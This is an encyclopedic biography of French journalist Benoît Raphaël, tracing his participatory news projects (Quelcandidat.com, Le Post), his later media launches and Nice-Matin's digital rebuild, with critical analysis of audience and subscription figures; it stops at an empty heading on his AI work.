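# Benoît Raphaël: French digital journalist, media founder and AI entrepreneur

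## Le Dauphiné Libéré and the 2007 election site Quelcandidat.com

Benoît Raphaël is a French journalist, author and entrepreneur who has launched several online news projects and now writes and speaks about artificial intelligence. In 2017 he co-founded Flint, a platform that uses AI to send readers personalised news by newsletter. Génération IA, a Flint publication, lists him among its writers. In 2007 he was at Le Dauphiné Libéré, a daily newspaper in the French Alps, where he ran a site for that year's presidential election that journalists and readers wrote together.

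### Participatory journalism in France around 2006

Participatory journalism is news production in which readers contribute articles, videos, tips or comments to a site that journalists run. The practice was still new in France. According to *La mobilisation du mythe du journaliste-reporter sur le web, nouvel Eldorado participatif ?*, by the communication researchers Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet (2009), Libération put blogs on its site in January 2004 and Le Monde followed that October, both during the American presidential campaign, but the two papers opened their articles to readers' comments only in 2006. The researchers trace the movement partly to web users' old hope for a medium without intermediaries and partly to distrust of the established press. AgoraVox, the best-known French "citizen journalism" site, started from that distrust and took as its model OhmyNews, a South Korean site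 with the slogan "Every Citizen is a Reporter".

In practice, readers mostly sent opinions. Carlo Revelli, who founded AgoraVox, complained that his contributors often commented on the news but rarely investigated anything. Newspapers had trouble deciding what to do with the material they received. Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet (2008), in *L’encadrement des contributions « amateurs » au sein des sites d’information*, found that Le Monde hosted more than 900 blogs and over twenty forums but kept them separate from its journalists' work, and that its newsroom made little use of them. Rue89, a news site that started in May 2007, ran readers' articles in the same layout as the staff's. This was closer to what the trade called pro-am (professional-amateur) production, in which paid journalists and unpaid or lightly paid contributors make content together.

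An editor who invites the public to write also has to decide whether to moderate contributions before or after publication. Moderating beforehand keeps a text offline until the newsroom approves it. Moderating afterwards lets readers converse without waiting for approval, but a defamatory message can stay online until somebody notices it and the newsroom removes it. Le Figaro and Libération paid an outside company, Conciléo, to moderate their comments. The editor of Libération's site admitted to Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet that this meant letting outsiders manage the paper's relationship with its readers, and that it made the comments harder to use.

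### "Demain tous journalistes ?"

Little is on record about Raphaël's earlier posts in the regional press. *Benoît Raphaël*, a speaker biography from the world association of news publishers (WAN-IFRA), starts in 2007 and does not mention Le Dauphiné Libéré. Cafébabel's *Participatory journalism*, an interview from spring 2007, describes him as a 36-year-old journalist at the paper.

His thinking from the period is easier to follow, because he kept a blog. He started it in January 2006 and called it "Demain tous journalistes ?" ("Tomorrow, everyone a journalist?"). The title puts a question mark after a slogan of the day: Chaudy, in *Journalisme participatif*, files "tous journalistes !" under the utopian talk that surrounded such sites. Raphaël wanted to work out how the internet and blogs might threaten his trade or enrich it, and to try out new forms of journalism. Most of what survives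 of the blog in print comes from a case study of the election site, by Pignard-Cheynel (2007), in *Lorsque la dimension participative d’un site de presse questionne les pratiques journalistiques*. (She dates the first post to 27 January 2007, presumably a slip for 2006, since she also quotes posts from January and February 2006.)

In one of those January 2006 posts, Raphaël set out his ideal of local news. He wanted reporters back in the neighbourhoods and small communes, looking into whatever bothered residents, such as why an eleven-year-old is always hanging about in the street, or why the mayor promises one thing while the opposite happens outside a reader's door. Sometimes the paper would even solve the problem, and it would at last be "useful" to its readers. Pignard-Cheynel places this in the tradition of public journalism, an American movement whose members believed journalists should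 encourage civic debate and action as well as inform people.

A month later, he warned that when readers do the writing without guidance or a professional involved, a "small elite" of people who can express themselves more or less well soon takes over the discussion. He asked whether citizen journalism was popular or something for a small group of intellectuals.

Later counts support his view that a small minority contributes most of the content. Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet report that 14% of AgoraVox's authors wrote 62% of its articles, while the 58% who wrote least produced 13%. At Rue89, over fifteen months, a tenth of the registered commenters wrote 80% of the comments. It is less certain that professional guidance solves the problem, because Rue89's journalists moderated the comments under their own articles and often joined in, and a small minority still wrote most of the comments. Commenting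 is a looser activity than writing articles, and the Rue89 figures don't show what would have happened without journalists, but they are a reason to doubt that such guidance is enough.

### How Quelcandidat.com worked

Quelcandidat.com ("which candidate") went online on 12 February 2007, about ten weeks before the first round of the presidential election. Cafébabel calls it moncandidat.info, which looks like a mistake, because Pignard-Cheynel and Jeff Mignon, who helped Raphaël launch the site, both give the address as quelcandidat.com (Mignon in *Le Post*, 2009). At first the site mentioned Le Dauphiné Libéré only discreetly. Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet note that the paper displayed the connection more openly as the site succeeded, which suggests that it had wanted some distance from an experiment that might have gone wrong.

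The newsroom consisted of two of the paper's journalists, Raphaël and Jean-Paul Fritz. They renewed a front page of about a dozen articles every day, while a feed from the news agency AFP updated automatically. Much of their work was monitoring press sites, YouTube and Dailymotion for anything on the campaign. They signed articles "La Rédaction" ("the newsroom") when they had compiled them from agency copy or press releases, and used their own names when they had done the reporting themselves.

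Readers could comment on everything, including the agency dispatches, without registering or waiting for approval. Pignard-Cheynel considers this an innovation for an online newspaper. Each new comment triggered an email to the newsroom, and Fritz recalled that these emails came every two minutes at the busiest times. He estimated that there were thousands of comments, perhaps tens of thousands, but nobody had a tool to count them.

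Readers' articles also went straight online, in a section called "Journal des internautes" ("internet users' journal"). Raphaël wrote in March that about fifteen articles, videos and suggestions arrived each day. In two other sections, where readers could propose their own programmes or put questions to the candidates, the newsroom had to approve texts before they appeared.

When the journalists had doubts about something already online, they took it down while they discussed it. They then restored it, asked the author to change it, or deleted it. Grounds for deletion included incitement to racial hatred, defamation, violent or obscene material, and advertising. A short note giving the reason replaced the deleted text. This was fairly careful moderation after publication, and unlike Libération or Le Figaro, the site had journalists do it.

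A quiz, however, accounted for roughly 80% of visits in the first weeks. "Which candidate are you like?" asked 25 questions about politics, culture, society and psychology, and matched the user with a politician. Fritz said a new site needs something to create a buzz, "and our idea was the test". Raphaël says people came for the test and stayed because a surprising result made them grumble and react. That is plausible, and the volume of comments fits it, but nobody seems to have measured how many quiz-takers went on to read or write anything.

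The site's audience was large for two journalists with no publicity budget. Pignard-Cheynel reports 15 million page views and 1.5 million visitors in nearly three months. She compares this with almost 4 million visitors to Le Monde's site in April 2007 and about 1.5 million to Libération's. The comparison favours Quelcandidat.com, since its figure covers the whole life of the site and theirs cover a single month. The figures for the two national papers come from the audience-measurement firm Médiamétrie/NetRatings, but she gives no source for the site's own. Six weeks after the launch, Cafébabel estimated 40,000 to 50,000 visitors a day. If that rate had held throughout, the site would have had around 4 million daily visits, which is consistent with 1.5 million visitors if the average visitor visited on two or three days.

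### "Vu de La Murette"

The quiz drew the traffic, but a blog about La Murette, a village of 1,800 people in the Isère, best shows Raphaël's method. He said he had been looking for a lively commune whose mayor was open to this sort of experiment and had a sense of humour. Early in 2007 he contacted the mayor, Raymond Grillon, who listed about forty residents with varied backgrounds and political leanings. Grillon's only condition was that they want to talk and write. About twenty accepted, including business owners, retired people and teachers, most of them already active in village associations. The site called them "village reporters".

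Raphaël described the project as a two-month interactive report in two voices, his and the bloggers'. He met the group every fortnight, or every week when the campaign was busy, with no agenda. Between meetings they used email and a private discussion group. The first posts introduced the shops, sports facilities and local heritage, which one of the bloggers later called a rather tame beginning. These posts gave people who mostly didn't know each other, and mostly had never blogged, time to get used to the project.

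He then introduced politics, first asking about the mayor's decision not to sign for any presidential candidate (in France a candidate needs the signatures of 500 elected officials to stand). For other topics, he gave the bloggers 24 hours to send him a few sentences each, combined the answers into a single post, and let them continue the discussion in the comments. Some residents shot and edited their own videos, including a report on polling day in the village. The group also held a debate at the town hall between two national politicians, Didier Migaud and Gérard Longuet.

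Bloggers on the village blog sent each new post to Raphaël, who published it. He added a short introduction explaining who was writing and what the text responded to, and he often closed with a question to readers such as "And you, what do you think?" He sometimes rewrote the headline to make it catchier, but he deliberately left the prose alone. "Even the grammatical mistakes get through," one blogger told Pignard-Cheynel. A year earlier, Raphaël had praised the newspaper L'Alsace for keeping badly written comments on its blog, arguing that people have to learn to speak in public.

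That seems to conflict with his statement to Cafébabel that on the election site "we rewrite the texts, redo the titles and the opening paragraphs". He may have meant the site as a whole, where the journalists had no standing agreement with the authors. The hands-off rule had limits even in La Murette, where he rejected texts that strayed from the blog's subject or had them rewritten.

He also refused some texts for being partisan. A blogger who was a Socialist activist recalled that when he and others wanted to declare their preference for the left's candidate, Raphaël said no because the blog had no balance between left and right. He did not object to political conviction, and one of the blog's central items was a video in which residents from the main political camps each explained their values. It seems he refused only to publish a series of endorsements from one side without any from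 the other. The rule is easy to defend for a newspaper's site during a campaign, but it meant that whether a villager could say how he would vote depended on what his neighbours sent in.

Participation was again concentrated in a small elite. About half of the twenty bloggers were particularly active, and the group hardly grew. Raphaël tried to compensate by filming two regulars in the village café giving their views on politics in their own words. A critic on the blog dismissed the video as lowbrow. Several of the bloggers also disliked it at first, but later accepted that the café was part of La Murette. The episode supports his 2006 warning, since the bloggers would probably not have gone to the café on their own. It also shows how much the variety of voices depended on one journalist who had the time to spend nearly three months in the village.

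### The union's objection and Raphaël's answers

A box on the site's home page invited readers to "become citizen journalists". On 31 March 2007, members of the journalists' union SNJ at Le Dauphiné Libéré and Vaucluse Matin, some of them Raphaël's own colleagues, published a protest. They wrote that they had nothing against internet users joining the debate, but they rejected the term "citizen journalist" and warned of a "devaluation of the profession". *Le « journalisme citoyen » en ligne* (Trédan, 2007) describes journalists of the time defending their profession by refusing newcomers. The SNJ members took a milder position, accepting the newcomers' participation but objecting to calling them journalists.

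Raphaël gave his side of the argument in the Cafébabel interview, from about the same time. He thought the press had brought the crisis on itself because journalists were too close to power, and some had shut themselves in an ivory tower and would not admit their errors. But readers, he said, had "no desire to take over journalists' role". They wanted to debate, give their opinions and pass on information, and the journalist's job was to check, sort and order what they sent. He criticized AgoraVox, which in his view looked like the people's media although most of its contributors were journalists, experts or famous people.

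When the interviewer suggested that participatory sites carried opinion rather than information, Raphaël partly agreed. He said the first photograph from Thailand of the 2004 tsunami appeared on a private citizen's blog fifteen minutes before the international press had the story. Yet in the same answer he said that scoops would remain the journalist's privilege. These claims are in tension, but he may have meant that an amateur can be first with a picture by being in the right place, while an exclusive that requires investigation needs a professional.

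Raphaël called paying citizen journalists a tough question, but he opposed it. The Tessier report, submitted to the French government that February, had suggested treating them much like local press correspondents, the part-time contributors on whom regional papers rely. Raphaël said that anyone who works with a newspaper by supplying information, "even a regular columnist", must be paid. But he argued that citizen journalists only want to take part in the debate and check what journalists write, and that paying them would create "castes" among contributors and, at worst, give some of them too much power.

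The caste argument follows from his worry about elites, because a newspaper would presumably pay the fluent and prolific contributors who already dominate. But his distinction between a contributor and someone who works with the paper is weak. La Murette's bloggers went to regular meetings, took on subjects at a day's notice and delivered finished videos, and it is hard to see what a columnist does that they did not. Keeping contributions unpaid is also obviously convenient for the paper, and the interviewer did not press him on this.

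Raphaël later moved towards the union's position on the term "citizen journalism". In an undated video interview, Social Media Club's *SMCFaces #13*, he said of citizen journalism, "I do not believe in that." He defined journalism as the profession of organising, assembling, verifying and releasing information, and said he now preferred "enriched journalism", in which professionals draw on experts, witnesses and citizens. He had written of "citizen journalist" internet users at the launch of Quelcandidat.com, but he already described much the same division of labour in 2007.

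The site closed a few days after the presidential election. Le Dauphiné Libéré moved part of it to a page for the parliamentary elections, then deleted that page after the vote. Only the village blog continued, renamed "L'Esprit de La Murette" and hosted on the newspaper's own site. Fritz took it over when Raphaël left the paper to become editor-in-chief of Le Post.

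## Le Post: a news site written by journalists and readers

After the 2007 elections, Raphaël moved to Le Monde Interactif, the online subsidiary of the national daily Le Monde. In September it launched Le Post, a national news site that journalists and readers produced together, and he ran the editorial side. *Le Monde launches web 2.0 experiment* (Tomlin, 2007) reported the launch on 13 September, although Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet date it to October. Raphaël planned content "oriented towards pedagogy and entertainment", with an emphasis on witness reports and comment.

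### Why Le Monde kept it separate

Le Monde Interactif already ran lemonde.fr, the largest general news site in France, but did not open it to readers' articles. When Miller (2009) asked why in *LePost.fr how amateurs produce valuable journalism*, Raphaël answered that "you can't really experiment when you have a strong brand", because mistakes and untried methods might damage it. According to Tomlin's report, another motive was to attract younger readers.

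Money was at stake as well as reputation. Le Monde owned 66% of the subsidiary, and the Lagardère group held the rest until November 2010. *Les travailleurs du Web* (Dupuy, 2013) reports that part of the subsidiary's profits went to the printed daily, which regularly lost money. An experiment that hurt lemonde.fr could therefore have hurt the newspaper's finances.

Le Post was thoroughly separate from Le Monde, with its own newsroom, name and design. Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet found in 2008 that lemonde.fr mentioned it only in an advertising box, while Le Post mentioned Le Monde only in its legal notice. They compared this with the distance Le Dauphiné Libéré initially kept from Quelcandidat.com, and doubted that Le Post could have been published under the Le Monde name, since the site was "everything Le Monde is not". However, Le Post borrowed some staff from lemonde.fr. In 2010 France's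 competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, listed it in the group's internet division alongside the sites that extended the printed titles.

Later sources give Raphaël a larger role in Le Post. Both of his 2009 interviewers call him editor-in-chief. By 2011 the Social Media Club was calling him a co-founder, and a later speaker biography, NEXT Conference's *Benoît Raphael*, credits him with launching the site "in conjunction with Le Monde". These descriptions are compatible if he helped design Le Post before it opened, which seems likely because he ran its newsroom from the first day. But Le Monde Interactif owned the site, so he was not a founder in the sense of someone who starts and owns a company.

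### How a reader's article reached the home page

The fullest account of the newsroom is Mignon's *Le Post*, a February 2009 interview in which Raphaël, as editor, describes his own site. Mignon, a figure who had worked with Raphaël at Quelcandidat.com, disclosed that the two were friends and that his own firm had once worked on a redesign of Le Monde.

A member's article went online before anyone at Le Post had checked it. A team of moderators then looked for illegal content, breaches of the site's guidelines and rumours. Next, the "coach", a journalist in charge of the community, checked members' submissions and looked for witnesses. The article then went to one of four specialists, who covered crime and accidents, politics, media, and the internet. If it looked interesting, the newsroom checked it using what Raphaël called "fast fact checking", a set of techniques he did not describe.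 Two desk journalists put together the home page, where most articles combined amateur and professional work.

According to Dupuy, from 2008 a proofreader at lemonde.fr checked even breaking stories before publication, and longer pieces also went through an edition head and a sub-editor.

Raphaël's journalists often started with what newspapers, blogs, Twitter and YouTube had already published. They collected the best of it, then added facts or checked the claims, including those made by other journalists. He compared the newsroom to a radio station's, where a story develops in stages through the day. Each journalist also had a small group of trusted amateurs, whom they taught the basics of the job and sometimes met in person. The amateurs followed the press, television and radio for the newsroom and sent in links with quotations.

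Readers sometimes helped with the checking. Raphaël's example was a video about Gaza that the public television channel France 2 had put out without verifying. He said an amateur enabled Le Post to work out that it was a fraud. It is a good example of what a large group of attentive readers can do, though he gave only this one in both interviews.

When Mignon asked whether the newsroom double-checked amateur content, Raphaël said "Absolutely", but in his next answer he said only that it checked each *interesting* contribution. The second claim is much more plausible, because members were sending at least 400 articles a day. A single coach reading all of them in an eight-hour shift would have had a little over a minute for each.

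The moderators must have done most of the work, but Raphaël did not include them in his list of staff. They may have been among the people Le Post shared with lemonde.fr, where, according to Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet, moderators were not employees of the paper and had little contact with its newsroom. If so, the moderators saw everything but did not know how to investigate it.

In October 2009 Raphaël told Miller that the home page carried only around 70 articles a day, when members were posting about 500. At most one amateur article in seven could have appeared there, and probably fewer, because the journalists' articles also took up space. A false story by an unknown member might stay online without the newsroom examining it, but it was unlikely to get much prominence.

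### Members, staff and pay

Le Post's newsroom was small for a national site. Raphaël told Mignon that an editor managed nine journalists, but the jobs he listed add up to eight: the four specialists, the two desk journalists, the coach, and a video journalist who made a continuous "zapping", or collage of clips from different sources. He may have counted the editor as the ninth. The rest of the team consisted of Raphaël, a product manager, a marketing director, an advertising salesperson and two developers.

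These journalists published about 40 articles a day, against about 400 from amateurs. Members also wrote 6,000 comments a day. Raphaël said the ten-to-one ratio "does not mean anything" because the newsroom reacted to members' contributions and built on them. He has a point, since counting articles gives a paragraph about a television programme the same weight as a day's reporting. The totals are therefore a poor measure of what either group contributed.

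The number of people writing is harder to establish. Raphaël said the community had 25,000 members, that 1% of them produced content, and that 1,000 were very active, but 1% of 25,000 is only 250. He may have been counting frequent commenters among the 1,000, or the 1% may have been a rule of thumb. In October he repeated a saying that one Twitter user in a hundred creates content, ten reply and the rest stay silent, and he put the share of Le Post's *readers* who contributed at 2%. If only 250 people had written the 400 daily articles, each would have published more than one and a half a day. A thousand authors seems more realistic. Either way, a small minority wrote the site, as at AgoraVox and Rue89.

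Most of them earned nothing. The exceptions were the "guests", invited bloggers and columnists who received half of the revenue, with a guaranteed minimum of €350 a month. Raphaël did not say how many guests there were or how often they earned more than the minimum. The staff journalists were young and new to the trade, and he said they made "the minimum salary for the job".

The arrangement was consistent with what he had said about pay in 2007, but it also divided contributors into the "castes" he had warned against then, paid guests and the unpaid members who supplied most of the articles.

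### Audience and finances

The site grew quickly. Mignon cites the measurement firm Nielsen for an audience of 2 million in November 2008, and OJD, the body that audits French newspaper circulation, for more than 7 million visits in January 2009. In October 2009 Raphaël put the audience at about 2.5 million unique visitors a month, again citing Nielsen. (Unique visitors are the different people or devices that a site counts in a period, however often each returns.)

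NEXT Conference's biography of Raphaël gives a higher figure for Le Post of 3.2 million monthly unique visitors "two years after its launch", which would be the same autumn, with a team of 12. It names no measurement firm, and the figure may come from an unusually good month or from the site's own statistics, which often run higher than a panel's. The 2.5 million figure is safer because it has an outside source.

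Contributions grew at a similar rate. Between the two interviews, amateur articles rose from about 400 to 500 a day and comments from 6,000 to 8,000, while the professionals' output stayed at 40. If these figures are right, the same few journalists had a quarter more articles to look through. But several of Raphaël's answers to Miller repeat his February answers almost word for word, so the 40 may be the old figure.

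Le Post was not yet making money in February 2009. Raphaël expected it to break even in 2010, but nobody seems to have published results for the site showing whether it did. Le Monde Interactif's profits don't show this either, because they could have covered a loss at Le Post.

### Tabloid subjects and unpaid work

Mignon admired Le Post but noted that many people found it rather tabloid. Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet described it as a popular site that leaned towards "trash" news and celebrities. Raphaël himself told Miller that Le Post was "more 'popular' than Le Monde", with more politics, crime, accidents and internet buzz, and gave this difference as a reason for having a separate site.

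Le Post was not the only participatory site to borrow from the popular press. Pélissier and Chaudy (2009), in *Le journalisme participatif et citoyen sur Internet*, examined seven others and found shock headlines, dramatic pictures and a lot of red at Rue89, whose founders came from Libération. They also concluded that few poorer people seemed to take part in this kind of journalism, however much the sites appealed to "the people". Popular subjects might attract contributors beyond the articulate few whom Raphaël had worried about in 2006, but he did not make that argument in either interview, and there are no figures on who Le Post's authors were.

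A more serious criticism, from Pignard-Cheynel and Noblet, is that Le Post lacked the strong guidance from journalists that distinguished Rue89. Rue89's staff asked promising commenters to write articles, advised contributors beforehand and reworked good comments into articles. Raphaël in effect answered this criticism when he described Le Post's coach and small groups of trusted amateurs. He did so nine months after the researchers presented their work, so the newsroom may have tightened its methods in between. Still, a journalist can only coach a few dozen people, and the site had a thousand active members, so the regulars probably got guidance comparable to Rue89's while most of the others got only moderation.

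The other complaint was about labour. An anonymous reader who commented under Mignon's interview called Le Post a way of exploiting journalists and would-be journalists, and said it showed what a staff of 14 could do with "an endless supply of galley slaves". Raphaël did not reply there. The comparison is exaggerated, since nobody had to write for Le Post and many members presumably enjoyed it. But the business depended on them. Le Post sold advertising on a site where amateurs wrote about nine in ten articles, and it paid only the guests.

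Later writing on the American Huffington Post develops the same objection. In an extract in the French review Contretemps, Simonet describes a site that was free to read, made almost all its money from advertising and kept its wage bill very low by relying heavily on unpaid outside contributors. Le Post's guaranteed minimum made it somewhat more generous, but ordinary members contributed on the same terms.

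### "Enriched journalism"

In February 2009 Raphaël still spoke of "citizen-journalists" when he described the coach's work, though he mostly said "amateurs". By June 2011 he had dropped the idea of citizen journalism. He told the Social Media Club "Je n'y crois pas tellement" (roughly, "I don't believe in it all that much"), which the club's English translation turned into a blunter statement that he did not believe in it.

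The "enriched journalism" he preferred keeps the division of labour he had described at Le Post. (The translation omits one of the journalist's tasks he listed in French, "mettre en scène", to stage.) Le Post had asked its readers to join the site and write articles, whereas in 2011 Raphaël wanted journalists to use what people were already saying on social networks. A newsroom can use this material without hosting or moderating 400 amateur articles a day. It can also choose whom to listen to, which would make checking easier but gives editors back the power to decide who gets heard.

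### Replacement by Le Huffington Post

Raphaël had left Le Post by then. He was still its editor-in-chief in October 2009, and in 2011 he was leading digital strategy at the Nouvel Observateur group, where he launched Le Plus. His exact departure date does not seem to be public.

Le Post continued for about a year after Raphaël left. On 23 January 2012, Le Monde launched Le Huffington Post, the French edition of the American site, in partnership with the Huffington Post's parent company and the banker Matthieu Pigasse. AFP's *French version of Huffington Post online on Monday* (2012) said that the new site would incorporate Le Post, and Blitz Quotidiano's *Arriva Huffington Post francese Anne Sinclair alla direzione* described the two sites as having merged. Anne Sinclair, a well-known former television journalist, became editor of the new site and promised that it would be largely devoted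 to debate.

The new site used the American design and logo. According to *Huffington Post's French version goes online* (2012), it combined opinion columns, news gathered from elsewhere and interactive features, so its readers would have been familiar with some of Le Post's methods. We cannot tell from the merger whether Le Post had failed commercially. Le Monde may have wanted to stop losing money on it, or to give its American partner a site that already had an audience. AFP noted that the original Huffington Post had relied on unpaid columnists, but did not say whether Le Post's guests would keep their €350 a month.

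## Le Plus, Le Lab, Trendsboard and Nice-Matin, 2010 to 2016

Raphaël drew on his time at Le Post to develop a model for other publishers, which he called the "Google Newsroom". According to Online Journalism Blog's *More 21st century newsroom ideas*, he wanted them to "forget that old idea of merging newsrooms" and build a single one on the web, "where everything happens", and he dismissed the rest as "just appearance".

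Over the next few years he launched products for a news magazine, a radio station and a regional newspaper group. According to his WAN-IFRA speaker biography, as an adviser he sold "ready-to-launch strategies based on data and creativity" and "operational leadership", meaning he offered to run launches as well as recommend them.

Most of the audience figures for this period also come from his biographies. The WAN-IFRA biography shares whole sentences with *Benoit Raphael*, his profile on Thinkers360, a directory of business speakers. He probably supplied the text for both, so their agreement does little to confirm the figures.

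### Le Plus

In 2011 Raphaël led digital strategy for the group that published the weekly news magazine Le Nouvel Observateur, and he launched Le Plus there. WAN-IFRA calls Le Plus a "participative platform" and credits him with creating it. The Audiencers' *Benoit Raphaël* uses the looser phrase "à l'origine de" (roughly, "behind"), which leaves more room for colleagues to have contributed.

Le Plus had a narrower purpose than Le Post. The magazine advertised "opinion pieces from Le Plus" when promoting its Windows app in the Microsoft Store, whereas Le Post's members had also sent in news, including crime and celebrity stories. Opinion suits a magazine, and an editor can judge an argument without sending anyone to investigate it. But an opinion site also favours people who already write well, the "small elite" Raphaël had worried about in 2006.

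He had also changed his mind about brands, or at least his new employer disagreed with Le Monde. Le Monde had kept Le Post under a separate name because mistakes there might damage the newspaper. Le Plus also had its own name, but its web address was part of the magazine's. That gave Le Nouvel Observateur a stronger reason to vet contributions, since readers would blame the magazine for bad ones.

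NEXT Conference says Le Plus had 1.6 million unique visitors and credits it with increasing traffic to the group's sites by more than 70%. The audience figure is plausible, since Le Post had drawn a larger one. It is harder to accept that Le Plus alone caused the 70% rise. If "traffic" means visitors, the group's other sites would have needed a starting audience below about 2.3 million, even if none of Le Plus's visitors had used them before. That is possible for a magazine group, though Lemonde.fr had almost 4 million visitors in April 2007. The rise may well have happened, but Raphaël was in charge of the group's whole digital strategy that year, and other changes he made could have contributed to it.

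### Le Lab

Le Lab was a political news site that Raphaël launched in 2012 with Europe 1, a national radio station. The biographies call him its "co-creator" but don't name the others. Like Le Plus, it used a web address belonging to its parent.

NEXT Conference describes Le Lab as "a publication with deep social media integration". This fitted the "enriched journalism" Raphaël had recommended in 2011, since journalists could build a story from a politician's tweet and the replies to it.

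NEXT Conference reports that Le Lab, a political site, "claimed" 600,000 unique visitors four months after its launch. If it opened in the first weeks of 2012, its fourth month fell around the presidential election of April and May, when interest in politics was at its highest. The figure would then reflect the site's peak audience rather than how many people returned in an ordinary month.

According to the same biography, 13% of Europe 1's audience came from Twitter, ten times the national average. This must mean website visitors, but it could refer to the whole Europe 1 site or only to Le Lab. Either way, Twitter was unusually important for a French site, though 87% of visitors came from elsewhere.

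In March 2012, Raphaël launched an iPad application on the French elections for AFP and the public broadcaster Radio France.

### Trendsboard

At the end of 2012, Raphaël and the linguist Jean Véronis co-founded Trendsboard, a company that made trend-detection software for newsrooms. Such software generally counts how often words, names or links appear online and flags those spreading unusually fast, so that an editor can assign a story before other newsrooms do. NEXT Conference does not describe which sites Trendsboard's software monitored or what editors saw on the screen.

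The idea followed from Raphaël's earlier sites, where journalists and trusted amateurs had monitored other media by hand. A program could do some of this continuously and cover far more sources, but it could not determine whether a popular story was true.

Véronis, a professor at Aix-Marseille University, brought expertise in natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse human language. In *In memoriam of Jean Véronis*, a notice for the French association in that field, Paroubek (2013) recalled that Véronis already had an international reputation when he became its president in 2000, and that his blog made him known outside universities. He had also written a book with the linguist Louis-Jean Calvet about Nicolas Sarkozy's vocabulary. This background made him a natural partner for Raphaël, who wanted software to follow public debate. NEXT Conference promotionally calls Véronis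 a "semantic algorithm genius".

Fifteen of France's largest media companies worked with Trendsboard to test an early, unfinished (alpha) version of its software, according to NEXT Conference. The test shows that publishers were curious, but not how many of them later paid. In January 2013, Trendsboard raised €500,000 to develop the business.

Véronis died in an accident on 8 September 2013, less than a year after the launch. His death must have been a serious loss for a small company that depended on language technology, but Trendsboard survived, and its technology later became the basis of Flint.

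### Rebuilding Nice-Matin's digital department

Raphaël's best-documented work as a consultant was for Nice-Matin, a group in the south of France that published three regional dailies with a combined average circulation of about 134,000. It filed for bankruptcy in 2014, and several large media groups bid for it. The employees formed a cooperative to buy it and started a crowdfunding campaign on Ulule. WAN-IFRA's *French case study in crowdfunding brings journalism closer to its audience* (2014) reported on 22 August that they expected to reach their initial goal within days and would continue raising money afterwards. They raised more than €400,000 and, with backing from the businessman Bernard Tapie, bought the group.

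Raphaël arrived after the purchase. WAN-IFRA later reported that the new management had called him in to lead the paper's digital work. The last members of the digital department had left in a round of redundancies, and web revenue was below €300,000 a year. Raphaël said the group had no money, so he could not invest or hire from outside.

He instead recruited around 20 people from other departments who had little or no digital publishing experience. He chose them for their personality, openness, motivation and "personal passions", and put them in a new open-plan office close to management and the rest of the journalists. Google provided €600,000, which eased the money problem.

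The team released a test version of its new website in September 2015, five months after the department was created, and kept the old site running alongside it. Hundreds of readers gave their opinions in a Facebook group called "Keep calm, work in progress". The final version followed in early 2016, along with new mobile apps.

The Nice-Matin group says, based on its own measurements, that its digital audience grew by 150% in 2016 and its mobile traffic by 317%, both from a low base. ACPM, the French audience-measurement body, counted nearly 23.5 million page views in June 2017, 35% more than a year earlier.

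### #monjournal

In December 2015 the team began testing a digital subscription called #monjournal ("my newspaper"), at €9.90 a month. It combined a paywall with solutions journalism, which covers responses to social problems as well as the problems themselves. Damien Allemand, a former reporter who became the group's head of digital, said the team expected people to resist paying for news they were used to reading free. So it offered membership of a community along with the articles.

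Raphaël's biographies describe this model as "based on crowdfunding". The 2014 Ulule appeal came before he arrived, but Nice-Matin also used crowdfunding to sell the subscription itself. A campaign invited readers to "adopt a duck" (*canard*, "duck", is French slang for a newspaper) by buying a subscription in advance, with extras such as special events and the chance to suggest topics. The advance sales brought in money early and tested whether anyone would pay.

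Five reporters worked on the solutions section. At an editorial meeting they chose three possible topics and prepared a short outline of the issues in each and some solutions they might look into. Subscribers voted for one, and the reporters spent about a month on it, publishing 10 to 30 articles, many with video and graphics. Topics included homelessness, school bullying and terrorism. The reporters added a sixth question to the usual who, what, when, where and why. Allemand gave it as "what can we do about this now?"

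Subscribers could also vote for or against published stories. The Media Leader reported that they could choose interests so that they saw only the news they wanted. The paper held an event every two weeks where subscribers could meet.

The section came close to the local journalism Raphaël had described in January 2006, when he wanted reporters to look into whatever bothered residents and sometimes help solve it. Readers had written much of the content at La Murette and Le Post for free, but at Nice-Matin they paid to read the work of professionals. This avoided the old arguments about unpaid labour and moderation, but it left readers with less power, because they could only choose among three topics that the journalists had picked.

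In *Le journalisme de solutions, de la matière pour agir*, Audenaerde (2017) reports critics' objections that a journalist who presents one solution and leaves out others gives a biased picture and makes a political choice, and that the resulting articles can be hard to tell from publicity. The vote at Nice-Matin did little to address the first objection, because subscribers chose the topic, not the solutions reporters would examine. Nice-Matin replied that it had not become a "good news" paper and that its reporters used fieldwork and data to identify problems before looking for answers.

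Solutions journalism also fits badly with breaking news. About two weeks after the July 2016 terrorist attack in Nice, Aurore Malval, a reporter at the paper, tried to report on how a city rebuilds after such a trauma. She told a conference in March 2019 that she gave up because it was "way too soon".

### The 250% claim

Thinkers360's profile of Raphaël credits his paywall model with "+250% subscriptions in 2 years". Audenaerde reports that the online version had 2,200 subscribers before the launch and more than 7,500 two years later. That is a rise of about 240%, so the claim is fair, allowing for rounding.

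Solutions Journalism Network's *A solutions section that funded the future* (2017) reports that the paper attracted 7,000 paying subscribers in a year and a half. Audenaerde's figures suggest that this total includes 2,200 existing subscribers, which would make the gain about 4,800.

Even over two years, the number of digital subscribers grew by only 5,300, about one for every 25 print copies. At full price, those 5,300 would pay around €630,000 a year, roughly the size of Google's one-time contribution. That is still a good result for a local publisher that had no digital staff not long before.

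Subscriptions didn't fund most of the online recovery either. Allemand said the group made nearly €3 million on the web in 2016, a third of it from subscriptions. Even 7,000 people paying €9.90 every month would have brought in only about €830,000, so the subscription revenue probably included something else, such as a share of the print bundles that came with #monjournal. The other two-thirds, presumably mostly advertising, grew alongside a completely new website.

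The effect of solutions journalism is also hard to separate from that of the events, the paywall and local loyalty to a paper whose staff had just saved it. The most direct evidence comes from Malval, who said solutions stories converted 13% of readers into subscribers, against 6% for other stories, and held readers for six minutes instead of two. These percentages probably cover only people who had already reached a subscription offer, because 6% of everyone who opened an article, an audience in the millions, would be far more than the 10,000 subscribers she reported. The comparison still favours solutions stories, but the paper published only 10 to 15 of them a month and about 600 articles a day, so ordinary news could have brought in more subscribers overall.

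The increase to 10,000 came under the team Raphaël had recruited, after he had moved on to Flint. The employees lost control of the company to NJJ, the holding company of the businessman Xavier Niel. The Autorité de la concurrence (2020) cleared the takeover that January. NJJ also had controlling interests in the publishers of Le Monde and L'Obs (formerly Le Nouvel Observateur).

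## Flint and his public commentary on AI, 2017 to 2026

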